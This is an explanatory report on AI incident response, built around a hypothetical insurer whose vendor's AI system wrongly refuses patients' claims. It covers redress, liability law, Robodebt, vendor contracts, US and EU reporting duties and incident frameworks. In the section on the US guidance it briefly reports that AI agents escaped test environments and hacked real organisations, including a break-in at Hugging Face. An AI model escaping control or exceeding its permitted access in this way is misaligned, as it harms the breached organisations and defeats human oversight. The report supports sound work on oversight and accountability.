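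Suppose the insurer's refusal letter says only "not covered" and gives the patient 14 days to appeal through a website, and the clerk who confirmed the refusal also decides the appeal. A patient in hospital may miss the deadline, and one who does appeal can't tell which policy clause to dispute and has little reason to trust the clerk. The insurer could fix most of this by quoting the clause in the letter, accepting appeals by telephone, assigning a different reviewer and promising an answer within a week. To learn from appeals, it would also have to send the successful ones to the people who can change the system.

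### Finding every patient who was wrongly refused

Suppose the insurer detects the faulty update after 5.5 days, the average detection time with a daily review of 100 random requests. By then the system has refused 1,320 requests, about 330 of them wrongly. The old version would have made about 110 wrong refusals in that time, so about 220 of the 330 are due to the update.

No file shows which 220, because a wrong refusal looks the same whether or not the old model would also have made it. The insurer could run the requests through the old model again, but that model's answers vary, so an approval now would not prove it would have approved the request then. The patients' redress does not depend on which group they fall into, since all 330 had policies that covered their treatment. The distinction matters mainly when the insurer and the vendor decide how to share the cost.

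The insurer therefore has to review all 1,320 refusals. A random sample of 100 would give a fair estimate of how many were wrong, but would identify only about 25 of the wrongly refused patients. Reviewing only the requests that the old model now approves would miss most of the 110 patients it would also have refused.

For each refusal, staff need the doctor's request and notes, the policy in force that day, the decision letter and the patient's contact details. The model version and time of each decision show where the review should start. Staff also have to ask patients what happened next, such as whether they borrowed money for an operation or gave up on having it, because the logs don't contain this information.

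If staff are also checking the system's 240 new refusals each day, they have time for about 260 old ones a day, so the review takes about five working days. They should begin with the patients for whom delay is most dangerous. If reviewers overlook a third of the wrong refusals, 110 patients will still get nothing. A second reviewer could reread the 1,100 refusals the first upheld. If the second reviewer also overlooks a third of the wrong ones, and the two make their mistakes independently, about 37 patients will still get nothing. The number would probably be higher in practice, because a confusing policy is likely to confuse both reviewers.

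Waiting for complaints would be much cheaper but miss almost everyone. If 5% of refused patients appeal, the insurer will hear from about 16 of the 330, and probably not from the sickest.

The insurer also owed treatment to the 20 patients a day it wrongly refused before the update, but reviewing one year of old refusals, about 73,000 files, would occupy the same staff for more than nine months. A reasonable compromise would be to review the files of patients with the most serious conditions first and write to the others, offering each a new decision on request. Many of them would not reply, so the insurer would still have to work through the remaining files as staff became available.

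### Checking that a fix works

A test of the repaired system needs both the 330 requests it wrongly refused and requests that staff have confirmed it was right to refuse. Without the second group, a system that approved every request would pass. Each request should go through the system several times, because a single correct answer may be luck.

The vendor could also adjust the system's instructions to handle these particular requests correctly without solving the general problem. To guard against this, the insurer can give the vendor half of the cases for the repair and keep the other half for the test.

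Old cases cannot show how the system handles new requests, so the next stage is to run it on live requests while a clerk checks every refusal before the letter goes out. If the vendor had removed only half of the fault, the system would make about 220 refusals a day, 40 of them wrong, or 18%, compared with 10% before the update. The insurer could check 300 refusals, which takes about a day and a half, and accept the repair if no more than 41 are wrong. A system back at its old error rate would pass about 98% of the time, and the half-repaired one about 2%. These figures assume that the clerks catch every error.

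After the insurer lets the system send refusals without approval again, it should keep reviewing a daily sample of them, because new kinds of request will continue to arrive. It can also add the failed cases to a permanent test set and run that set after each update, since a later version could bring the fault back.

This process only shows that the update's effect is gone. To correct the 20 errors a day that were already occurring before the update, the insurer and the vendor would have to find out what the wrongly refused requests have in common.

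### Who has to pay, and what the patient must prove

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

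The airline argued that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its website and, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Popchanovska and colleagues report that Air Canada said it would comply.

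Moffatt did not have to explain how the chatbot worked or find out who had built it. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many deployers, since a customer deals with the company, not its software supplier.

The insurer's patients have a simpler claim because they have a contract with the insurer. A patient has to show that her policy covered the treatment and that the insurer refused to pay for it. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the vendor, if the contract between them allows it.

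Claiming for an injury is harder, because the patient must also prove that the refusal caused it. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with her condition get worse even with prompt treatment, and 50 get worse if treatment is late. The delay then harmed 20 of the 50, so there is a 40% chance that it harmed any one of them. In a court that requires proof that the delay more likely than not caused the injury, all 50 could lose if they had no other evidence, although the insurer had injured 20 of them. A voluntary scheme could avoid this result by paying each of the 50 patients 40% of the full compensation.

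### Rights to contest a decision and to have it explained

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may fully automate a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face stricter conditions and generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

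If the clerk who confirms each refusal does not read the file, the insurer has only a weak argument that its decisions are not fully automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If Annex III does not cover the insurer's system, its patients do not have this right.

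An explanation can help a patient contest a refusal, but it does not reverse the refusal itself. If the insurer tells her that the system relied on clause 12, she can point out that clause 14 covers her operation. Like complaints, both rights help only people who know about them and use them.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

An injured patient could also consider a claim against the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The maker of a defective component, which could include the model's developer, can be liable too. A manufacturer is still liable if the defect was introduced later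 by an update under its control.

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

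The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a patient who paid €9,000 for her own operation would have to claim from the insurer under her policy. The directive does cover a patient's loss of the ability to walk, but the vendor could still dispute that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the vendor could argue that misreading an insurance policy makes a system inaccurate, not unsafe. The patient could reply that such a mistake foreseeably delays treatment, and courts have yet to settle the question.

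If the vendor put its system on the market before the directive's start date, the 1985 rules still apply, unless a later change is substantial enough to make the system a new product.

### Robodebt: redress for hundreds of thousands of people

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. It used no machine learning. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so their truthful reports of no income would look false. The government issued debts to people who could not explain the difference.

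According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government made most of the refunds in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. A first settlement of about A$112 million followed. Its payments, made in September 2022, resembled interest on the money people had repaid.

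A public inquiry then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The first settlement had rested on incomplete evidence, and victims received more only because the records survived and someone forced their release.

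The new scheme lets most claimants choose between a quick fixed payment and an individual assessment.

| Claimant | Payment | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Someone from whom the government collected money that they did not owe | A$1,750 fixed | None |
| Someone who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid | A$1,000 fixed | Evidence of some loss |
| Anyone in the first two rows who chooses individual assessment | Depends on the loss, with caps such as A$50,000 for psychiatric injury | Details and evidence of the loss |
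| Someone with a psychiatric illness after the death of a person close to them, to which a Robodebt contributed | Individual assessment only | The relationship, the illness and the causal links |

Fixed payments are cheap to administer, and people don't have to prove their distress years later. But someone who was briefly annoyed receives the same amount as someone who went hungry, so the scheme also needs individual assessments. The insurer could similarly pay a fixed sum to every patient it wrongly refused and individually assess those who say they suffered more.

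The first settlement did not require people to register, but the second did, and only about 34.4% of those eligible had registered by the time of the judgment. Beach did not take this as a sign of dissatisfaction, since many of the victims may struggle with any official procedure. He considered registration justified because the new settlement was more complex. Complexity is a strong reason to require registration for individual assessments, but a weaker one for the A$1,750 payments, which require no evidence and for which the government already had the data. Cost is a better reason, because if all 381,000 people who had paid something qualified for A$1,750, the total would be about A$667 million, well above the A$475 million available. A smaller automatic payment would have reached more people.

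SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Of the A$475 million in compensation, A$35 million goes to the company that financed the case. After that and some small deductions, about A$440 million remains, an average of roughly A$3,500 each if every claimant is eligible. Any compensation left over when the scheme ends returns to the government.

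Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. Individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped. The government also plans to exempt the money from tax, income tests and recovery rules, as the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains. Without these exemptions, a payment could reduce the recipient's welfare benefits.

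SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about that amount. If the figure was calculated this way, it includes about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected, so the government actually paid about A$1.4 billion.

### How organisations respond to AI incidents

Robodebt is an extreme case. To find out what usually happens after an AI incident, Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three public databases and used one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses reported in each article. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error removed nine more. The model then labelled each of the other 6,893 entries with up to five of 32 response types.

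The table shows how often some of the main types appeared. The ranges cover the three databases, and an entry can count in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
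| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% |

Compensation was reported in fewer than one in six of these entries, and the true share is lower because the category that includes compensation also covers measures such as removing a product from an app store.

Two people who independently labelled 300 entries agreed with the model at least as closely as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the labels are reasonably consistent. However, some labelled responses may never have taken place. Popchanovska and colleagues stress that they recorded what articles reported, including promises, and did not check whether anyone carried out a response or whether it worked. For example, Air Canada's statement that it would update its chatbot counts as a response whether or not it did so.

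News outlets also cover lawsuits more than quiet repairs, so the figures probably understate how often companies correct their systems. They may understate redress too, because the article used was usually the first one linked to the incident, and compensation can take years. For example, an early article about Robodebt could not have mentioned either settlement.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that organisations typically suspended or withdrew a system only after harm had occurred and outsiders had put pressure on them. Because they sampled publicly known incidents, they were likely to find this pattern. Measuring how well remedies work would require following the same incidents for several years and asking the people harmed what they received.

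## What providers and deploying organisations agree in advance

The insurer needs the vendor's help to find the date of the faulty update, recover the policy clauses the system retrieved and return to the old model. If their contract does not cover this help, the two companies have to negotiate it while the system continues to wrongly refuse 60 patients a day.

The contract sets out what each company owes the other. A joint response plan is their agreed procedure for handling incidents, including whom to call and how quickly each person must act. A contractual right to see logs "promptly" is of little use late on a Friday if nobody at the insurer knows who at the vendor can retrieve them.

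### Notice of updates and incidents

The contract could require the vendor to run a fixed set of 2,000 old requests before changing the model, the standing instructions or the document search, and to give ten working days' notice if more than 20 decisions changed. The faulty update would probably have changed about 40. A duty to announce "major" updates would not have helped the insurer, because the vendor's team leader classed that update as minor. The threshold has to allow for decisions that vary by chance, and urgent security fixes need an exception. The vendor also needs a matching promise from the developer, since it can't announce a change it doesn't know about.

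Both companies should have to report incidents to each other. Otherwise, the vendor could learn from another customer that the new version misreads policies and not tell the insurer, or the insurer could find that the extra refusals were wrong and not tell the vendor.

The contract also has to specify how sure a company must be before it gives notice. If the vendor spends five days confirming a suspicion, the insurer wrongly refuses another 200 patients in the meantime. If the vendor instead warns at once and only one warning in three is right, the insurer rereads 100 refusals for each of three warnings to catch one real problem. This takes a little over half a day of its staff's time and prevents most of those 200 wrongful refusals, so early notice is well worth the false alarms here.

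### Severity levels

Severity levels determine how fast people must respond and how senior they must be. Without shared levels, the vendor may treat a fault at one of its 1,000 customers as minor while the insurer treats it as an emergency.

The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, sets three risk levels for incidents. An accurate system that occasionally gives wrong recommendations can be low risk, but only if it does not affect areas such as healthcare or employment. Clear evidence of harm in those areas usually makes an incident high risk. By this standard the wrong refusals are high risk, even though 97% of the system's decisions are right.

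### Logs, audits and help with investigations

The contract should specify which records the vendor must keep, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over. Otherwise the vendor can delete the version numbers on its normal schedule, or deliver them when the insurer no longer needs them. If the developer keeps nothing under a zero data retention agreement, the vendor's copy may be the only one.

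Without audit rights, the insurer has to rely on whatever certificates the vendor chooses to show. But the vendor can't easily let every customer audit it. If 1,000 insurers each took up two days of the vendor's staff time a year, the vendor would need about nine people working on audits full-time. The insurers could share one yearly audit and each keep the right to a separate one after a serious incident.

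An investigator who has access to the records may still need a vendor engineer to explain them, or to rerun the hip request on both versions of the model. Without a clause requiring such help, the vendor can refuse or charge whatever it likes. The insurer has no contract with the developer, so the vendor has to arrange the developer's help in advance.

### Suspension rights

The insurer needs the right to restrict or suspend the system without paying a penalty. If it still owes the vendor a fee for every request the system would have decided, it has a reason to leave a faulty system running. The vendor needs the right to reverse its own updates quickly. It also needs a narrower right to suspend the whole service, with as much warning as the danger allows.

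### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Without one, the insurer might have to compensate its patients and then prove in court that the vendor broke the contract. A liability cap limits how much one party has to pay the other.

Suppose the insurer pays the vendor €300,000 a year and the cap equals one year's fees. The update causes 220 extra wrong refusals before anyone notices, and each costs €3,000 to correct, for a total of €660,000. The vendor pays at most €300,000 and the insurer pays at least €360,000. The vendor would pay no more than the cap even if the damage were ten times as large, so the contract gives it no financial reason to limit harm above that amount.

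Without a cap on liability, however, one fault could bankrupt a small vendor, so small vendors would charge much more or refuse to sell. A reasonable compromise is a higher cap for failures that the vendor can easily avoid, such as not announcing an update.

### Model clauses and developers' standard terms

Public bodies in the EU can use a voluntary set of model contractual clauses when they buy AI. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version covers logging, corrective action, explanations of individual decisions and audits. It leaves liability to the main contract, so a public health insurer that adopted it would still have to negotiate the liability cap.

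Developers write their standard terms to limit their own exposure. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business customers that use its models through its programming interface. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, quotes a version dated 17 June 2025 that it captured in May 2026. Under that version, Anthropic can suspend the service if a supplier it depends on has cut it off, and another ground for suspension concerns a material increase in the cost of providing the service. Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. The vendor, and with it the insurer, could therefore lose the model for reasons unrelated to patients' safety.

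Anthropic's terms also generally limit liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, which it has since replaced, set a similar limit with some exceptions. Both developers promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but that promise would not cover a patient's claim over a refused operation.

The EU clauses would govern the vendor's relationship with a public insurer, while the developers' terms govern its relationship with the developer. A vendor that accepts both could owe the insurer explanations and audits that the vendor cannot provide without the developer's help.

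### The ten practices in the US guidance

Providers and deploying organisations still have to turn contract terms into a plan that people can follow. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank ways of improving AI security. It ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks suited to AI supply chains third for cost-effectiveness, but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. The ranking reflects the experts' judgement, not measured results.

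The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. The last column of the table adapts them to the insurer.

| Stage | Practices | At the insurer and the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | The system can read policies but cannot make payments; both companies name people on call |
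| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Staff review refusals, and managers plant test errors to check the reviewers |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The vendor preserves the logs; the insurer sends every refusal to staff |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | The repaired version passes a test on live requests before it refuses anyone unaided |
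| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | The insurer writes to patients; the companies inform the authorities where required and publish what they learned |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed a summer in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Wrong refusals are not a "control incident", so the insurer would have to apply the practices to a problem they were not written for.

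The agencies advise organisations to write down how they will respond to each of a set of defined scenarios and to build ways to quickly block or terminate an agent's activity. They also recommend running drills, opening a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, and using severity scores. They list these scores as an area for future work, so for now companies have to devise their own.

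According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. At the insurer, a senior manager could decide when the repaired system may again refuse requests by itself. But the first restriction should not have to wait for that manager, because the system wrongly refuses another seven or eight patients every hour.

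### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers a wider range of failures. It is mainly for security teams, and many of its detailed examples are attacks, such as poisoned training data. But its incident types also include declining accuracy, harmful outputs and algorithmic bias, so it fits the wrong refusals better than the US guidance does.

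The framework has five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activities. It recommends a playbook for each type of incident, with instructions for detecting it, judging its severity, containing it, repairing the system and telling people. The US guidance makes reporting a separate stage, whereas CoSAI's playbooks include a communication plan with pre-approved messages.

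CoSAI also gives an example of a responsibility table, in which an engineer takes a model offline, an incident commander is accountable, the legal team advises and the communications team is kept informed. All four roles could belong to one company. In the insurer's case, though, the commander works for the insurer and the engineer who can roll back the model works for the vendor, so the commander cannot simply order a rollback. The joint plan has to state which of the commander's requests the engineer must carry out without first asking the vendor's management.

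### An example from alarm to closure

Suppose the vendor installs the faulty update on a Monday morning, and the insurer's daily review of 100 random requests raises an alarm at one o'clock the following Monday. The system has refused 1,320 requests since the update, about 330 of them wrongly. It made 120 of those refusals on the morning of the alarm, and the letters for those 120 have not yet gone out.

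| When | Who acts | Who is told | Decision due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 13:00 | A reviewer finds the day's fifth wrong refusal | The insurer's incident lead | Whether the alarm is real, after a second reviewer rereads the five files |
| 13:30 | The incident lead holds the day's letters and sends every refusal to staff | Claims staff and the vendor's engineer on call | Which severity level applies |
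| 15:00 | The engineer finds the version change and preserves the logs | The incident lead and the developer | Whether to roll back |
| 17:00 | The vendor begins the rollback | Other insurers using the new version | Whether to roll back for them too |
| Tuesday | Both companies' lawyers review the facts | Authorities, where the law requires it | Whether the incident is reportable, and by when |
| Tuesday to the next Monday | Staff reread the 1,320 refusals, most urgent first | Patients and their doctors, as staff find each error | Which refusals to reverse and what redress to offer |
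| Week 4 | The vendor supplies a repaired version, and clerks check 300 of its refusals | The insurer's senior manager | Whether to let it refuse requests unaided |
| Week 6 | Both companies review what happened | Their senior managers | Who pays, and which tests or terms to change |
| Week 8 | The incident lead checks the unfinished work | The vendor, and patients with open claims | Whether to close the incident |

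Holding the letters spares about 30 patients a wrong refusal, and the insurer can do it without waiting for the vendor's engineer.

Temporary measures need an end date, or the clerks may still be checking every refusal a year later. San José's template suggests classifying fixes by how long they will last, for example an emergency workaround that staff remove after four hours or a temporary one that lasts two weeks. It also requires a log of everyone who handles the evidence, signed at each transfer. This log would matter if the insurer and the vendor ended up in court.

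The insurer should close the incident only when staff have reread every file, the repaired version has passed its test and someone has taken charge of each unsettled claim. If it closed the incident at the rollback, everyone could easily forget the patients it had already refused.

### What a drill tests

A drill tests whether the people and systems named in the plan can do what the plan requires. Suppose five people have to act one after another and each is reachable 90% of the time. If their absences are independent, the chance of reaching all five is 59%. If each has a deputy who is equally easy to reach, the chance of having someone for every step rises to 95%. Both figures would be lower over a public holiday, when many people are away at once.

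In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An exercise can also improve the plan. CISA used the second exercise in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. San José's template calls for an exercise at least once a year.

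A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who may order a rollback, but participants can say they would restore the old model without discovering that the developer has already retired it. The insurer and the vendor therefore also need a technical drill, in which they restore the old version on a test system, retrieve last week's logs and send test refusals to clerks.

The vendor's engineers should take part. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services points out that recovery depends on machine learning engineers who may never have worked on an incident. Saul also recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what an organisation can isolate without halting its work, and the consequences of doing nothing. The insurer's tree would show that the insurer can hold back refusals and still send approvals.

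### What NIST's workshop found about responsibilities

The insurer and the vendor could divide this work more easily if there were an accepted standard for doing so. NIST held a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026 and published its findings in November as Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026). The report says that more than 400 people took part, and it lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work.

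The NIST agenda included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents. The speakers came from Hugging Face, NIST, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. None represented an organisation that, like the insurer, buys a finished system and uses it on the public, although such organisations may have been in the audience.

NIST's next steps may not help the insurer much. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and proposes separate work on each. The wrong refusals are a malfunction, but the proposed work on malfunctions focuses on national security and public safety.

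### Should each duty fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Without a standard, the companies need some principle for dividing the duties. A well-known one comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider". Applied to the contract, the argument goes like this:

1. If several parties could prevent a harm, society saves money when the one that can do so most cheaply does it.
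2. A party is more likely to prevent a harm if it has to pay when it fails.
3. The contract should therefore give each duty, and the liability for neglecting it, to the party that can perform it most cheaply.

Suppose the vendor can test an update for €20,000, while each of its 1,000 insurers would have to spend €5,000 to test it, or €5 million in total. The vendor should then do the testing. The insurer should review refusals, because rereading one might cost the insurer €10 but the vendor €25, as someone would first have to remove the patient's name and transfer the file.

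This assumes that the companies know in advance which of them can prevent a failure at the lowest cost. Wrong refusals can come from a model update, an outdated policy in the document store or a new phrase that doctors have started to use, so the developer, the vendor or the insurer might be best placed to prevent them. A clause that makes the vendor "responsible for accuracy" only postpones the argument over who should have prevented an error. The companies can avoid much of this problem by assigning tasks instead of results, such as having the vendor test updates and the insurer keep its policies current. These tasks will still not cover failures that nobody foresaw.

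The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may also lack the information it needs to do so. The vendor can reverse an update at little cost, but only if it knows that the refusals are wrong. Making the vendor liable for wrong refusals would encourage it to ask the insurer for review results, but would not oblige the insurer to provide them. A duty to share information therefore has to come before the other duties.

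The liable party may also be unable to pay. If the faulty update ran for 5.5 days at all 1,000 insurers and caused the same harm at each, putting it right would cost €660 million, more than twice the €300 million the vendor collects in fees each year. Liability beyond the vendor's assets and insurance cover would not compensate anyone or give the vendor more reason to be careful. The 1,000 insurers would have to bear the rest, and they should plan for that.

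Even when all three assumptions hold, giving a duty to only one party can leave too little protection. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, the vendor's test misses a fifth of the harmful ones, and each harmful update that goes undetected costs an insurer €660,000. If the insurer also tests each update, and its test independently misses a fifth of the harmful ones, it avoids an average of €10,560 in losses per update with a test that costs €5,000. The insurer should run the test even though the vendor could do the same work more cheaply. Although the principle is a good way to decide who must do a task, it is a poor reason to forbid or discourage others from repeating it.

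### Small deployers and reasons to withhold information

A small insurer may never get to negotiate any of this. A customer can accept Anthropic's commercial terms electronically, and an insurer with 50 requests a day has little to offer a vendor in return for better terms. But 100 such insurers together have 5,000 requests a day, two and a half times as many as the large insurer. They could negotiate jointly, if competition law allows it, or a trade association could publish standard clauses.

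Both companies also have reasons to say less than they know. If the insurer tells the vendor that a quarter of its refusals are wrong, patients' lawyers may later obtain the message. If the vendor admits a fault to one customer, the other 999 may demand compensation. Each company may hope that the other caused the problem.

The contract can weaken these motives by providing that notice of an incident is not an admission of fault, and that a company that gives notice late loses its liability cap. The first notice can contain only facts, such as the version number and the number of wrong refusals, and leave the cause for later. The companies would still have a reason to look less hard for faults, since neither has to report what it doesn't know. Requiring each company to carry out a minimum number of reviews, which the other can audit, makes it harder to avoid finding faults.

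### People who signed nothing

A contract between the insurer and the vendor protects patients only where the companies choose to protect them. The companies could settle the cost of the update privately and agree not to discuss it. An organisation whose computers an AI agent breaks into is in the same position as the patients, since it may have no contract with the company that runs the agent.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US guidance leaves victims without enough protection. The guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties and giving them a way to report incidents, but it is voluntary, so a victim cannot use it to force a company to answer.

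In many legal systems, the insurer and the vendor could give patients a right to enforce particular terms, such as a promise to reopen every refusal made by a faulty version. Companies rarely have a commercial reason to offer this right, so a regulator or a large employer that buys cover for its staff might have to insist on it. The liability cap does not normally bind patients, who can still claim their full loss from the insurer.

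Confidentiality clauses need an exception for messages to patients and authorities. Without one, the insurer might approve a patient's operation on appeal but feel unable to tell her that a faulty update had caused the refusal. She would then not know to ask about the two other treatments it had refused her that week.

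## Reporting incidents to authorities and to other organisations

The insurer and the vendor can agree on when to tell each other about a fault, but the law determines when one of them must also report it to an authority. Under the EU AI Act, that duty falls mainly on the vendor, which has not seen the patients' files.

### From the deployer to the authority

Suppose the insurer's system counts as high-risk, and a wrongly refused patient loses the ability to walk while she waits for her hip operation. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the insurer must immediately inform the vendor of a serious incident, and then the market surveillance authority. The vendor must then file the formal report under Article 73, once it has established a link between the system and the injury or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, so a fault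 that injured patients in five countries could require five reports.

The vendor must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before rolling back. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It must also notify the European Commission immediately, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the patient.

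For the uses in Annex III, Article 73 requires a provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on it. The provider would then report the patient's injury to the authority named in the other law.

### How long companies have to report

| Law | Who must report | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
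| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | When the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware |
| | | Death | 10 days | As above |
| | | Any other serious incident | 15 days | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers it |
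| | | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | When the developer discovers it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer learns of it |

The American figures come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which adds that an Illinois law will also set a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027. New York's deadline is not yet in force as of December 2026. None of the state laws would cover the insurer's wrong refusals, and no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent escapes its controls.

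The EU deadlines are maximums, so a provider that establishes on the third day that its AI system is linked to an incident must not wait until the fifteenth to report it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

The words "where applicable" could cause disputes about when the reporting period starts. Suppose the insurer learns of the patient's injury on 1 March and tells the vendor on 11 March. If the period starts when the insurer learns of the injury, the vendor has to report by 16 March. But the words may refer only to cases in which the deployer reports because it cannot reach the provider, and then the vendor has until 26 March. A cautious vendor would assume the earlier date, which is another reason to demand prompt notice in its contract.

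The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version, so providers should treat the 2025 text as provisional. They have time to prepare, since the high-risk rules begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

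### The separate EU route for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. If one of these models misread the insurance policies and a patient suffered serious harm, the vendor might have to report to a national authority and the developer to the AI Office. National authorities must notify the Commission, so it could connect the two reports, but only if both listed the same model version.

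OpenAI used this route after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. Under Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

### What a report has to contain

The Commission's template is for one legal duty, reporting serious incidents that involve high-risk systems. The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria and is meant to give different countries and organisations a common format. The Commission says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's.

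The OECD also asked the international standards bodies to turn its framework into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements, which the drafters are keeping compatible with the OECD's list. The draft is meant to set the minimum needed to describe an incident, and its definition includes near misses, which the Commission's form for serious incidents does not cover. The target date for the finished standard is October 2027. The table shows what the vendor might write under each of the draft's five categories.

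| Category | Possible entries for the faulty update |
|---|---|
| Administrative information | The vendor's contact details, the date, and whether this is a first or a follow-up report |
| Incident information | About 330 wrong refusals in 5.5 days, and one patient with a serious injury |
| AI system information | The system's purpose, the model version and the date of the update |
| Incident analysis | The new version misread policy clauses, and the old one would have made about a third of the same number of errors |
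| Other | Reports of the same fault from other insurers |

Incident information, which describes the harm, is the largest category, and the vendor needs the insurer's help to fill it in.

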